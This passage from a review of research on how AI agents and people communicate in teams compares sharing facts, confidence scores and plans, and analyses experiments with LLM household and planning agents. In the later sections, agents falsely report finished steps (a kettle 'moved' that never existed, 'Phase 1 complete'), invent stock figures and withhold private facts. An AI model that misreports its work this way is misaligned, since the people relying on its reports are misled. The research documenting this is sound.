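The last row of the table is the most surprising, because GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85 per cent of the mazes when it could see the whole map. Shi and colleagues conclude that more information doesn't necessarily help and can be hard to use in long or noisy messages. They describe this condition as the set-up that Davidson and colleagues studied, but Davidson's agents could see their whole dialogue and talk for up to 50 turns, while Shi's agents saw only their partner's latest response and had four rounds per move. The prompt for Shi's agents also ended by telling them that their moves were timed and that they should hurry up. Their near-zero success is therefore weak evidence about free conversation in general.

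The experiment doesn't show that sending confidence is better than sending facts, either, because none of the five message types was a plain list of the cells the sender could see. An agent sees 18 cells, and its whole map, hidden cells included, is 36 characters long. A set of probabilities such as "[0.8, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05]" takes 22. The map would only need to be sent once, since the walls don't move, while solving a maze takes at least forty messages with probabilities. The theory is meant for cases where a message is much smaller than the sender's observation, and these mazes hardly qualify.

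A list of cells would work only if the recipient could combine it with its own map. When Davidson and colleagues gave single agents both half-maps in one prompt, about a third of the models did significantly worse than with one complete map. The rest did not, so for many models, sending a map in a fixed format might well work better than any exchange of probabilities.

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. It tested 11 models on 32 tasks, including mazes, in which two agents each held part of the information and talked freely. On spatial tasks, four added instructions recovered 27 per cent of the performance lost by working as a pair. The instructions told agents to base claims on stated facts, ask for missing ones, write out the combined picture, and rework the answer before accepting it. Without the instruction to rework the answer, the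 recovery fell to 2 per cent. Part of the loss seems to occur because recipients don't check the combined picture, which a better message format wouldn't necessarily fix. The study didn't test probabilities, so the two studies can't be compared directly.

### Confidence alongside an answer

An agent doesn't have to choose between confidence and content. It can send its answer, the supporting evidence and a probability that the answer is right. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, to do this when one agent answers part of a question and another agent finishes the job. They then hid the probability, or replaced it with a random number, and left everything else in the message unchanged:

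| Task | Original probability | Hidden | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions, one agent handing over to another | 59.0% | 50.0% | 49.3% |
| Web questions, one agent combining two reports | 61.5% | 55.0% | 54.8% |
| Logic, second agent reviewing the first's answer | 76.6% | 76.3% | 73.9% |
| Mathematics, second agent reviewing the first's answer | 78.7% | 77.4% | 73.1% |

The probability mattered most in the web tasks, where the recipient could respond to a low one by searching again. In the review tasks, the recipient could see the whole problem and judge the answer itself, so hiding the probability hurt its performance only a little. Replacing it with a random one hurt more, because the recipient had learned to trust it. Training made the agents depend on the probability, so an ordinary model would probably be hurt less by losing it and might benefit less from having it.

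Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, looked at teams in which every agent sees the same question and tries to answer it. They warn that recipients may ignore a stated confidence even when it is accurate, so they trained agents both to give calibrated scores from 0 to 10 and to use the scores of others. With Llama 3.1 8B, the trained agents got 35.2 per cent on a difficult science test, compared with 29.0 per cent for a simple majority vote. But agents trained only to pick the best answer from the discussion, without the confidence reward, got 35.0 per cent. On an easier science test, the confidence-trained agents had a clearer lead, 85.4 to 83.2 per cent. (These comparisons start both sets of agents from the same varied pool of answers.)

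Sending a badly calibrated probability can be worse than sending none. When Fan and colleagues removed the part of training that directly matched probabilities to outcomes, the agents that combined two reports got 51.8 per cent of the web questions right. Similar agents trained without sending confidence got 54.8 per cent.

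## What does announcing a plan achieve?

Observations and probabilities help a team work out what needs doing, but they don't determine who will do it. In tests by Szlatincsán and colleagues, household agents still went for the same objects even when both knew where everything was. Guessing the partner's next action was a poor substitute for being told, because the guesses were mostly wrong.

Suppose the table needs two plates. One is in the kitchen cupboard and the other is in the sideboard. Both places are equally far from both agents, and an agent can carry one plate per trip. Both agents know all of this. The number of plates that reach the table after one trip depends on both choices:

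| | Partner goes to the cupboard | Partner goes to the sideboard |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes to the cupboard | 1 | 2 |
| Agent goes to the sideboard | 2 | 1 |

The agents can split the two plates in two equally good ways. If each picks a plate at random, they choose the same one half the time and bring 1.5 plates on average. Two copies of the same language model may do worse, because similar reasoning can lead them both to the cupboard. More facts can't help, since neither agent is missing any. But if one agent says "I am taking the plate from the cupboard", the other can go to the sideboard and the team gets both plates.

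The recipient doesn't need to be certain that the sender will keep to its plan. If the sender goes to the cupboard with probability *p*, the recipient can expect 1 + *p* plates by going to the sideboard and 2 − *p* by going to the cupboard, so the sideboard is better whenever *p* is above one half. If the sender carries out its plan 90 per cent of the time, the recipient can expect 1.9 plates. At 60 per cent it can expect 1.6, which is only slightly better than guessing.

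A convention would achieve the same thing without any message. The ideal team that Pynadath and Tambe describe settles its rules in advance, and one could be "the kitchen agent always takes the plate in the kitchen". Agents need to announce plans when no such rule covers the case.

### Why facts can't break a tie

Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Master-Mind*, give a formula that separates ties from missing information. They compare a team whose members each choose their own action with an expert who chooses for everyone. Even if every agent has learned its own part perfectly, the team's choices differ from the expert's by at least

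*G = TC(A | X) + Σᵤ I(Aᵤ; X₋ᵤ | Xᵤ)*

Here *A* stands for the expert's actions for the whole team, and *X* for all the information the agents hold when they commit to an action. Agent *u* holds the part *Xᵤ*, and its teammates hold *X₋ᵤ*. The sum on the right measures how much the teammates' information would reveal about the agent's own correct action. Sharing observations can reduce this sum to zero.

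*TC*, the total correlation, measures how much the agents' correct actions still depend on one another when every agent knows everything, so sharing facts doesn't change it. In the plate example, suppose the expert tosses a coin to choose between the two solutions. Each agent then goes to the cupboard half the time. If each agent copies its own behavior independently, all four combinations are equally likely, and two of them are collisions. The total correlation is ln 2 nats (about 0.693), or one bit. One agent could supply that bit by naming its choice. If the expert always used the same solution, as under a convention, the total correlation would be zero.

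### Two robots in a corridor

Vyaltsev and colleagues tested this with two simulated robots at opposite ends of a one-cell-wide corridor. The robots have to swap ends, and one side cell lets a robot step out of the way. At one point, either robot could go while the other waits. If both go, they collide, and if both wait, neither makes progress.

The researchers trained four types of small neural network on the two correct solutions. They then sampled 1,000 pairs of actions at the critical point from each of five trained copies. In three of the networks, each robot draws its final action separately, and about half of their pairs were valid, as if the robots had tossed coins. One of the three exchanges messages for four rounds before acting, but this didn't help.

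The fourth network, DMM, includes a tentative plan in its messages:

1. Each robot starts with random preferences among its five actions (waiting, or moving in one of four directions).
2. It sends these preferences to nearby robots, together with some learned features.
3. It reads its neighbours' messages, updates the probabilities of its own actions, and draws one action as a vote.
4. It moves its preferences a quarter of the way towards that vote and sends them again.
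5. After four rounds of this, it takes the action it now prefers most.

DMM chose a valid pair 94.8 per cent of the time, and did better when the same trained network ran for more rounds. For comparison, the last column shows what a very simple procedure would achieve. In this procedure, two agents announce "go" or "wait" at random, keep their plans if these differ, and choose again at random if they match.

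| Rounds | Valid pairs with DMM | Valid pairs with repeated coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.7% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 94.8% | 93.8% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 12 | 99.9% | 99.98% |

The similarity doesn't prove that the networks learned this procedure, but it shows why several rounds are useful. Agents that announce their plans simultaneously can announce conflicting plans, so they need a chance to revise them. If they take turns to speak, as many LLM agents do, one message is enough.

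Having a channel for plans did not guarantee that the networks would use it. During training, the researchers replaced the robots' votes with the correct action at least 80 per cent of the time, so that the plans were worth responding to. When they phased this help out completely, the share of valid pairs fell to 50 per cent.

They also altered the messages of a trained network in larger mazes with up to 80 robots, without retraining it:

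| What the neighbours received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Current plan and learned features | Baseline |
| Current plan only | Slightly lower |
| Learned features only | Much lower as teams grew |
| Learned features and the starting plan, never updated | About as low as without a plan |
| Complete messages, shuffled between robots | Much lower |

With the frozen plans, every robot kept revising its own plan, but its neighbours received only the first, random version. A plan therefore had to be current to be useful.

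These tests measure how much a trained network relies on plans, but a network trained without plans might find another way to coordinate. LC-MAPF is the fairest comparison because it has the same basic architecture, size and training data but sends no plans. DMM generally succeeded more often, though in some settings the difference was small.

### A plan message and its one-bit rival

*Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025) also used small networks, trained from scratch. Two agents start at random positions on a grid and have 200 steps to occupy two different goals. In the main tests, each agent sees only objects within two cells of itself.

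Their system, Intention Communication, produces a message in three stages:

1. The agent combines its last four observations with its teammate's previous message into a list of 64 numbers that summarises its situation.
2. A world model (a network that predicts what will happen next) imagines the next three steps. At each step it draws an action from the agent's own policy and predicts the resulting situation.
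3. Another network decides which of the imagined situations matter most and compresses them into eight symbols, each from an alphabet of eight.

The teammate reads the message on the next step. In the rival system, each agent sends a single 0 or 1, and the two agents have to learn what it means through training.

| Grid | No messages | One-bit message | Plan message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6, everything visible | Not reported | 89.4% | Not reported |
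| 6 × 6, limited view | Not reported | 31.9% | Not reported |
| 10 × 10, limited view | 0.0% | 30.8% | 99.9% |
| 15 × 15, limited view | 0.0% | 12.2% | 96.5% |

On the 6 × 6 grid, Hill and colleagues replaced every one-bit message with 0 after training. Success fell by only 0.8 points when the agents could see everything and 1.6 points when their view was limited, so the bit contributed very little.

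Despite the title, no agent in this study sends its percepts. The rival system sends one bit, which can mean anything, while the plan system sends 24 bits. Extra capacity alone would not have been enough for the rival, because most versions with more symbols or a larger alphabet never exceeded a 1 per cent success rate. The plan system's structure evidently made it easier to train. But 24 bits are also enough to state the sender's own position and both goals on a 15 × 15 grid, at eight bits each, so the natural comparison would have been an agent that sent those facts.

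The plan messages may also carry facts. The imagined steps start from a summary of what the agent has seen, and the training rewards any message that helps the team. A three-step forecast usually can't reach a goal on the larger grids, so some of the success may come from agents sharing what they have seen.

The score of 0.0 per cent without messages is also odd. Two agents wandering at random on the 10 × 10 grid would occupy both goals at the same moment about once in 5,000 steps, so they would succeed in a few per cent of episodes. The silent agents probably learned to do something worse than wandering, such as staying still.

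Neither of these studies used language models. *Towards Collaborative Intelligence* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to LLM agents under the name intention propagation. Each agent keeps a private intention, made up of its current goal and subtasks, and broadcasts it from time to time. A separate network turns the broadcasts into messages for particular teammates, so that each receives the goals that concern it. The paper reports fewer coordination errors in simulated environments. The LLM agents in CoBel-World also state their plans, but always alongside facts that only the sender knows, so the results don't show what the plans contribute.

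### Do goals help people more than beliefs?

*Modeling Communication of Collaborative Multi-Agent System under Epistemic Planning* (Alshehri, Miller and Sonenberg, 2021) cites two earlier studies for the claim that sharing goals helps human-agent teams more than sharing beliefs, but the experiments in those studies support a narrower claim.

*Communication in Human-Agent Teams for Tasks with Joint Action* (Li, Sun and Miller, 2016) uses Blocks World for Teams, a simulation in which a team searches rooms for coloured blocks and delivers them in a set order. Blue blocks are heavy, so a second agent must hold the door while the first carries the block out. The artificial agents follow hand-written rules and use no language models or training.

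In 360 runs with two artificial agents, sharing goals shortened the task much more than sharing beliefs, and sharing both helped only slightly more than sharing goals alone. This was mainly because, without goal messages, an agent kept looking for a colour that its teammate was already carrying to the drop zone.

Twelve people then each played three rounds alongside artificial agents. No round tested beliefs alone:

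| What the player was told | Average time |
|---|---|
| Everything | 4.92 minutes |
| Only information that would change the player's goals | 4.36 minutes |
| Only that a block had been delivered | 4.72 minutes |

Only the difference between the first two rows was statistically significant. The experiment therefore suggests that people do better with a selection than with everything, but it doesn't compare goals with beliefs.

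Li, Sun and Miller describe several experiments by Harbers and colleagues. Sharing intentions made teams of artificial agents faster, while sharing beliefs had little effect. When people took part, they felt better informed about what the agents were doing but did not finish sooner. Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, also found that when agents shared their beliefs about a human teammate's goals, people thought the collaboration was better, but performance did not improve.

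The best evidence that announcing a plan helps comes from human teams. Butchibabu (2016) studied groups of four people on a search-and-deliver task. According to Alshehri and colleagues, volunteering the next goal reduced communication and improved performance. They caution that the groups had trained beforehand, so the result may not hold for teammates who have never worked together.

### When each kind of message wins

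Even among artificial agents, goals don't always win. In 2014, Wei, Hindriks and Jonker, in *The Role of Communication in Coordination Protocols for Cooperative Robot Teams*, found that beliefs helped more. Singh, Sonenberg and Miller (2016), in *Communication and Shared Mental Models for Teams Performing Interdependent Tasks*, looked for an explanation by varying how closely the agents' jobs were linked. They ran 1,440 simulations in Blocks World for Teams with three main types of task:

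- Sequential: one agent or pair delivers the first three blocks and the other delivers the last three.
- Reciprocal: the two sides alternate, each delivering its own colours.
- Team: agents deliver blocks in any order, and some blocks need two agents to lift them.

When two agents did the sequential task, sharing world knowledge helped significantly more than sharing intentions. Each agent had its own blocks to find, so they were unlikely to go for the same one, and an agent told where a block was didn't have to search for it. The advantage of sharing world knowledge was smaller on the reciprocal task. On the team task, sharing intentions helped more in nearly every set-up.

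Sharing intentions became more important with four agents, two on each side. On the sequential task, sharing world knowledge had been faster, but with four agents the two kinds of message led to similar completion times. Partners on the same side could now pick the same block, which is the problem in the plate example.

Some larger teams slowed down when they communicated more, because several agents went after the same block once they heard where it was. In a test with joint lifting, teams did better when agents shared intentions within their pair and world knowledge with everyone than the other way round. Sharing intentions also took fewer messages in about two thirds of the set-ups.

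These experiments label messages loosely. Singh and colleagues' "intention" messages included one announcing that the sender had delivered a block, which is a fact. Li, Sun and Miller likewise counted the news that an agent had dropped a block as a goal message, and the news that an agent was holding one as a belief. A recipient could easily infer an agent's plan from the news that it was holding a block, but the rules apparently only told the recipient to delete the block from its map. An LLM agent might infer the plan, so the gap between goal and belief messages could be smaller for LLM teams.

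### The duty to say when a plan is over

A theory of teamwork from around 1990 describes what agents owe each other once they agree on a plan. Levesque (1990) contrasts a convoy with ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate through signs and rules but are not a team. Drivers in a convoy have decided to do something together, and the group behaves like one agent with its own beliefs, goals and intentions.

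Cohen and Levesque developed this idea in *Teamwork* (1991). Team members make a joint commitment to a goal. If one of them privately concludes that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant, it must establish mutual belief in this before it stops, so that everyone believes it, believes that the others believe it, and so on. If two agents have agreed to set the table for four and one finds only three plates, it has to tell the other before turning to something else.

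The theory doesn't account for the cost of communication. Pynadath and Tambe measured how much this matters by simulating two helicopters that must cross enemy territory. One, an escort, can destroy a radar station hidden somewhere on the route. The other, a transport, has to fly low at half speed until it knows the radar is gone. It may see the destruction itself, but otherwise it depends on a message from the escort. The researchers varied the transport's chance of seeing the destruction and the cost of the message, each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

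They compared several rules with a "locally optimal" policy, which calculates whether a message is worth sending at the moment the escort destroys the radar. One rule, from a system built by Jennings, always announces success. Another, from a system called STEAM, announces it if

*τ × C_mt > C_c*

where *τ* is the probability that some teammates will miss the news, *C_mt* is the cost of the resulting confusion, and *C_c* is the cost of the message.

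| Rule | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always announce | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| Never announce | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| STEAM, low cost of confusion | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium cost of confusion | 0.083 | 0.587 |

Always announcing and never announcing did equally badly on average, but in opposite circumstances. Requiring an announcement was most wasteful when messages carried a high penalty and the transport would probably see the event anyway.

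STEAM did better but made the same decision throughout a given setting. The locally optimal policy also depends on how far the transport still has to go. Even when the penalty for communicating is high, a message can be worth sending early in the journey, because a transport that doesn't know the radar is gone takes twice as long to cover the remaining distance.

A search through all possible policies found an even better one for cases where the transport is likely to see the event. The escort waits one step, then sends a message only if the transport is still flying low, because if the transport has sped up, it must already know about the event. This policy gained only 0.011 on average over the locally optimal one, and finding it took more than 150 minutes instead of under five seconds.

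The message in this example is an observation, since it reports that the radar is gone. The joint commitment lets the escort pick this fact out of everything it has seen, because the fact ends a goal that the team shares.

### What an announced plan costs

An announced plan goes out of date as soon as the sender changes it, whereas a report about plates stays true until somebody moves them. In the plate example, if the sender keeps to its plan less than half the time, the recipient does worse by trusting the plan than by guessing. If the sender keeps to it 30 per cent of the time, the team brings 1.3 plates on average, compared with 1.5 when the recipient guesses. The communication a plan requires therefore includes any updates that have to follow the announcement.

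Announcing a plan also commits the sender to it. Suppose the agent that claimed the cupboard discovers that the sideboard is three steps closer than it thought. If it switches without telling its partner, both agents will arrive at the sideboard. To avoid this, it has to keep to its plan or send another message proposing a swap, which may add more steps to its partner's route than it removes from its own. A tentative plan like DMM's commits the sender less, but the agents need several rounds of messages before they can act.

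Announcing a plan can also mislead the recipient. "I am getting the forks from the kitchen drawer" implies that the forks are there. If nobody has seen them and the sender is only 70 per cent sure, then three times in ten the recipient will skip the sideboard because of a wrong guess. In the bomb-disposal game that Li, Chong and colleagues ran, the agent that told its teammates it was moving to a room it couldn't reach created a similar problem. A safer message would be "I am checking the kitchen drawer for forks, but nobody has seen any yet". The recipient can then skip the drawer but knows that the team still needs forks.

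Teammates may also disagree about whether a plan can work. The robot in *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (2023) keeps track of which plans each teammate considers feasible. It searches ahead to decide whether to act, announce its intention, explain why a plan is feasible or ask a question. A partner that believes the cupboard is locked may not go to the sideboard when told "I am taking the plate from the cupboard". The sender would first have to explain that it has already opened the cupboard.

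## What goes wrong when agents choose their own words?

An LLM agent that writes free text can report a cup that isn't there or go off topic. A simulator that synchronises two world graphs can't make the first mistake, and a robot that votes for one of five moves can't make the second. CoELA's agents finished about as fast with free messages as without them, but later experiments have often gone worse. Four failures recur in them. Agents mention things that nobody has seen, repeat what everyone knows, withhold facts that only they hold, and agree before they have the evidence.

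### Fewer collisions, fewer finished tasks

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür gave PARTNR's robot and simulated human, each with a private world graph, a text channel. The pair worked in silence, with messages that each used up an action, or with free messages. A second version of the prompt encouraged the agents to write more. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the planner, the results were:

| Condition | Tasks completed | Average share of a task completed | Collisions | Dialogue turns per episode |
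|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 70.6% | 75.5% | 94.1% | 0 |
| Messages cost a step | 52.9% | 71.6% | 1.5% | 3.8 |
| Messages cost a step, encouraged | 47.1% | 61.5% | 0.0% | 4.2 |
| Free messages | 41.2% | 52.0% | 22.4% | 13.4 |
| Free messages, encouraged | 39.2% | 41.0% | 1.4% | 19.2 |

A collision here means that both agents chose their next action at the same moment and picked the same action on the same object. Without messages, agents collided almost every time, presumably because two copies of one model reason alike. Messages nearly eliminated collisions, but the teams finished fewer tasks. Duplicated work evidently did little harm, since two agents that search the same bedroom waste time but still find the cup.

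The time that messages take can't explain the drop, because success was lowest when messages took no time. Sharing information doesn't seem to be the cause either, because the stronger planners' success rates hardly changed when a program exchanged the world graphs in the PARTNR experiment by Szlatincsán and colleagues. These results suggest that the drop came from what the agents wrote.

When sending a message used up a step, success also fell by 36.8 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 5.0 points for Mistral Large. All three models date from 2024, and the samples are small. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür state that the Sonnet comparison covers 80 episodes, but every success rate in it matches a whole number of successes out of 51. It probably covers 51 episodes. If so, the fall from 71 to 53 per cent is a fall from 36 successes to 27.

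### Objects that nobody had seen

To find out what the messages contained, the researchers checked every object that an agent mentioned. Each object in the simulator has an identifier such as "toy_pineapple_0". A program picked the identifiers out of each message and looked them up in both agents' records of what they had seen by then:

| Who had seen the object | Messages cost a step | Free messages |
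|---|---|---|
| Both agents | 110 (22%) | 95 (25%) |
| Only the sender | 59 (12%) | 31 (8%) |
| Only the recipient | 5 (1%) | 4 (1%) |
| Neither | 337 (66%) | 245 (65%) |

Only the second row contains information new to the recipient. Across the conditions with dialogue, 60 to 69 per cent of mentions were of objects neither agent had seen.

Some of those mentions are harmless. An agent told to move the electric kettle may well write about the kettle before anyone has found it. The trouble starts when it writes as if somebody had found it. In one episode with free messages, the agents had to take a kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway and then put them all on a dining-room chair, but the simulated house contained no kettle. The robot first reported that it had moved the kettle, and at the same moment the human reported that it couldn't find one. A step later the human confirmed that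 the first phase was complete, while the robot wrote that it didn't know where the kettle was. The human replied that the kettle had already been moved. They agreed to skip the lamp and the backpack, and the human finally announced that it was placing the kettle on the chair. The talking agents completed none of this task, while the silent pair had completed 83 per cent of it.

Messages can also work as intended. In another episode, the agents had to put a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then move both to the kitchen shelves. The robot told the human which counter it had put the pineapple on and exactly what to do next. The pair completed the whole task, compared with a third of it without messages.

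### What the audit can miss

The program recognises only identifiers, so it misses an object that an agent calls "the lamp". Dongre and Hakkani-Tür had GPT-4.1-mini reread 60 messages, and it found 206 mentions to the program's 63. The program caught 73 per cent of these mentions when sending a message used up a step, but only 15 per cent when it did not. Most of the extra mentions were of unseen objects, so the published share is probably too low for messages that used no step.

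A false claim may also mention no object, so an audit of objects can't detect it. In the kettle episode, the claim "Phase 1 complete" caused the problem.

The audit may also make the opposite error and count things as unseen when an agent has seen them. It relies on the latest stored snapshot of each agent's world graph, which may lag behind events. In the pineapple episode, the robot's report named the pineapple, the toy food, a counter and the kitchen, and the audit counted two of the four as unseen by anyone. But the robot had just put the pineapple on a kitchen counter, so it must have seen at least three of them.

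The researchers also measure how much the two agents' knowledge overlaps, counting what each agent's partner has mentioned. Dialogue reduced this overlap, although with the unseen objects left out, the overlap grew. But a mention enters only the recipient's record, so if both agents have read "electric kettle" in their instructions and one then writes about it, their knowledge appears to diverge.

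Low collision rates don't prove good teamwork, either, because agents can avoid collisions by having one of them wait, as the human promised to do at the start of the pineapple episode. The logs make it plausible that the unseen objects in the messages contributed to the lost tasks, but the study doesn't include a run with those objects removed to test this.

### Too many ingredients

Agents also invent content other than objects. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, tested teams that had to make one joint decision from partial information. In two sets of tasks, two agents chose dishes for two guests, and each agent knew the stock of 40 to 60 per cent of the ingredients. The guests' preferences came as scores in one set and as incomplete personal descriptions in the other. In a third set, a leader and two workers divided up jobs that used private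 and shared resources. The table compares each team with a single agent that received all the information. Scores are percentages of the best possible result, and a plan that breaks a resource limit scores zero.

| Model | Menu from scores: team | One agent | Menu from descriptions: team | One agent | Job allocation: team | One agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.6 | 96.7 | 56.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 91.7 |
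| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.4 | 97.4 | 78.5 | 92.5 | 53.5 | 79.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.6 | 95.7 | 65.0 | 75.6 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.1 | 94.6 | 28.2 | 84.6 | 49.7 | 40.5 |

GPT-4.1-mini could plan a menu almost perfectly when it had the facts, but it almost never did so in conversation. One cause was that agents overestimated the stock of between 28 and 56 per cent of the ingredients in the menu tasks, depending on the model. Larger overestimates were associated with larger losses, but they accounted for only 8 per cent of the variation in losses in the tasks with scores and 4 per cent in the tasks with descriptions, so other errors must have mattered more.

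### Repeating what everyone knows

The household agents labelled each message with its purpose. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür measured what share of the objects mentioned in messages were new to the recipient, and compared it with the share expected if the sender had picked objects at random from its own record. When sending a message used up a step, messages labelled as plans were 15.5 points below the random level, and status reports were about equal to it. When messages no longer used up a step, status reports fell to 19.4 points below the random level because agents kept sending nearly identical updates.

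This score needs careful interpretation because a plan often should name things both agents know, as in "you take the blue cup". The formula also treats an object that nobody has seen like an old one, so an agent's score drops when it mentions a kettle it hopes to find.

People have the same habit. Stasser and Titus reported in 1985 that discussion groups dwell on information their members already share. In their design, now called a hidden profile, the shared facts favour one option, but the private facts, once combined, show that another is better. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod covered 25 years of such studies. As Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Consilience*, it found that groups discussed much more shared than unique information, and found the right answer significantly less often than groups whose members all had every fact.

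Part of the reason is arithmetic. If each of four people has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that only one of them knows has a 30 per cent chance of coming up, while a fact that all four know has a 76 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁴) and may come up more than once.

For HiddenBench, which uses hidden profiles, Li and colleagues took five of the 65 tasks from studies of people, wrote three by hand and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if single GPT-4.1 agents solved it at least 80 per cent of the time with all the facts and at most 20 per cent with only their own share. Teams averaged 30.1 per cent and single agents with every fact averaged 80.7 per cent, but results varied widely between models. Teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 67.1 per cent after discussion, while teams of GPT-5-nano gained nothing from it. A model could do well alone and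 badly in a team, as GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did, scoring 75 points lower as a team than as a single agent with all the facts.

When every agent already has all the evidence, messages can do little more than repeat it. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) compared three ways of organising a team (debate, a shared blackboard, and a coordinator that hands out subtasks) with a plain majority vote that used the same amount of computation. None of the three beat the vote on any of six benchmarks where every agent had all the information. Organised teams did beat it on a task whose answer was spread across more documents than one agent could read, because they could divide the reading.

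### Keeping private facts back

Repetition would do less harm if agents also shared their private facts. To test whether unshared facts were what held teams back, Li and colleagues added everything each agent knew to its first message. On 18 of the tasks, this raised the scores of GPT-4.1 teams from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent and those of Gemini 2.5 Flash teams from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent. Adding a secretary that summarised each round helped much less, with GPT-4.1 teams reaching 24.1 per cent and Gemini teams 71.3 per cent, since a summary can't contain facts that nobody has mentioned. Prompting agents to share was also less effective than adding the facts directly. On three tasks where GPT-4.1 teams normally scored 23.3 per cent, telling agents to share all their information raised the score to 46.7 per cent, and telling them that they had different information raised it to 36.7 per cent.

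Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, ran HiddenBench on a newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Its agents stated private facts in full only 1.7 per cent of the time. The check looked for the exact wording, so it will have missed paraphrases. But a separate copy of the model was right in only 25.6 per cent of cases when given the full transcript, compared with 35.9 per cent when it had no notes and 89.7 per cent when it had every fact. The discussion lowered accuracy because it consisted mostly of facts that favour the wrong option.

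The benchmark is partly responsible because its prompt limits each reply to one or two sentences, which leaves little room for evidence. But brevity doesn't seem to be the main cause. When Imel and colleagues added a request for a full and careful reply, accuracy rose by 1.0 point for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B, and either gain could be due to chance.

If agents hold back private facts, one remedy is to prioritise information that few agents have mentioned. On HiddenBench, Qwen2.5-7B chose correctly 91.3 per cent of the time when its notes contained only the private facts, more than 20 points better than with all the facts. With only the shared facts, it was correct 5.6 per cent of the time. But the rare facts in HiddenBench are always the useful ones, and real teams can't assume this.

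Imel and colleagues therefore built CrossProfile, which varies who knows what while the facts stay the same. One of its 60 scenarios is a hospital that has to choose between three suppliers of scanners on price, electrical safety and speed of repair. There are twelve facts:

- Five support the right choice. One is that the best supplier's bid was about 8 per cent below the others.
- Three mislead, although they are true and to the point. One is that a rival has passed every electrical safety inspection.
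- Four are irrelevant, such as a design magazine's criticism of a supplier's logo.

Each group of facts is either known to all four agents or divided among them, which gives eight arrangements. The agents state everything they know, and a rule then picks the facts that go into a short set of notes for the final decision. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B when the notes had room for roughly 60 per cent of the material (in the first two rows, the irrelevant facts are private):

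| Who knows what | Rarest facts first | Facts on the stated criteria first | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting facts private, misleading facts shared | 96.7% | 74.4% | 53.9% |
| Supporting facts shared, misleading facts private | 22.2% | 67.2% | 76.1% |
| Average of all eight arrangements | 64.0% | 72.6% | 64.5% |

Putting the rarest facts first helps only if the misleading ones are widely known, and on average it does no better than chance. Choosing facts that bear on the stated criteria is safer, but it still includes misleading facts that concern those criteria. Across all the selection rules, accuracy rose with the margin by which supporting facts outnumbered misleading ones in the notes. When that margin was four or more, the model was right 96 per cent of the time.

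The notes also listed which agents had stated each fact, and the model gave extra weight to facts with many names beside them. In the setup from the table's first row, with all the facts in the notes, removing the names raised accuracy by 14.4 points for Qwen, 13.3 for Llama and 24.4 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Where the widely known facts were the useful ones, removing the names lowered Qwen's accuracy by 10.6 points. The researchers had given the shared facts to every agent, so a fact with four names beside it was no better supported than a fact with one. Household agents probably need a tag showing who saw an object, but a model can mistake a list of everyone who repeated a fact for independent confirmation.

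### Agreeing too soon

Once agents agree, they are unlikely to share the facts they haven't yet mentioned. In the household tasks, one agent sometimes wrote that a phase was complete, the other confirmed it, and both stopped with work still to do. Pairs that sent no messages kept working on the same tasks and finished them.

An agent that is right can even give in to teammates that are wrong. In one of the job-allocation cases described by Wang and colleagues, three agents saw 63, 74 and 204 units of a shared stock of ingredients. According to the prompt, the total was the sum of these figures, which is 341, and a planning tool had proposed an allocation that fitted it. Each of the two workers mistook its own figure for the team's limit and objected. The leader wrote that it could see a much larger amount but would go along with the team's concern. The team never produced a valid plan.

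More discussion doesn't reliably prevent this. When Li and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on HiddenBench, accuracy rose from 10.8 per cent after 5 rounds to 23.3 per cent after 15, then fell to 13.3 per cent after 20, though these figures come from three tasks and are noisy. Discussion also helped larger groups less, adding 35 points for groups of three and less than one point for groups of seven, but the groups worked on different and fairly small sets of tasks.

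Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, have a formula for when a group can recover from a wrong majority. It uses three rates:

- *c* is how often an agent that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- *a* is how often an agent that has done this also adopts the answer privately.
- *γ* is the net rate at which open disagreement moves agents towards the right answer. If agents who face unanimous disagreement reconsider with probability *ρ* and then choose correctly with probability *r*, *γ* = *ρ*(2*r* − 1).

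Suppose nearly everyone starts out wrong. In each round, the few agents who are right multiply by a factor of 1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*. Their number grows only if *c* is below

*c\** = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*)

With *ρ* = 1, *r* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.5, *γ* is 0.6 and the threshold *c\** is about 0.55. The correct minority grows by 16 per cent a round if agents hide 40 per cent of their disagreements, but shrinks by 17 per cent if they hide 70 per cent. The threshold also falls as agents become quicker to adopt what they have said, and is 0.4 when *a* = 0.9.

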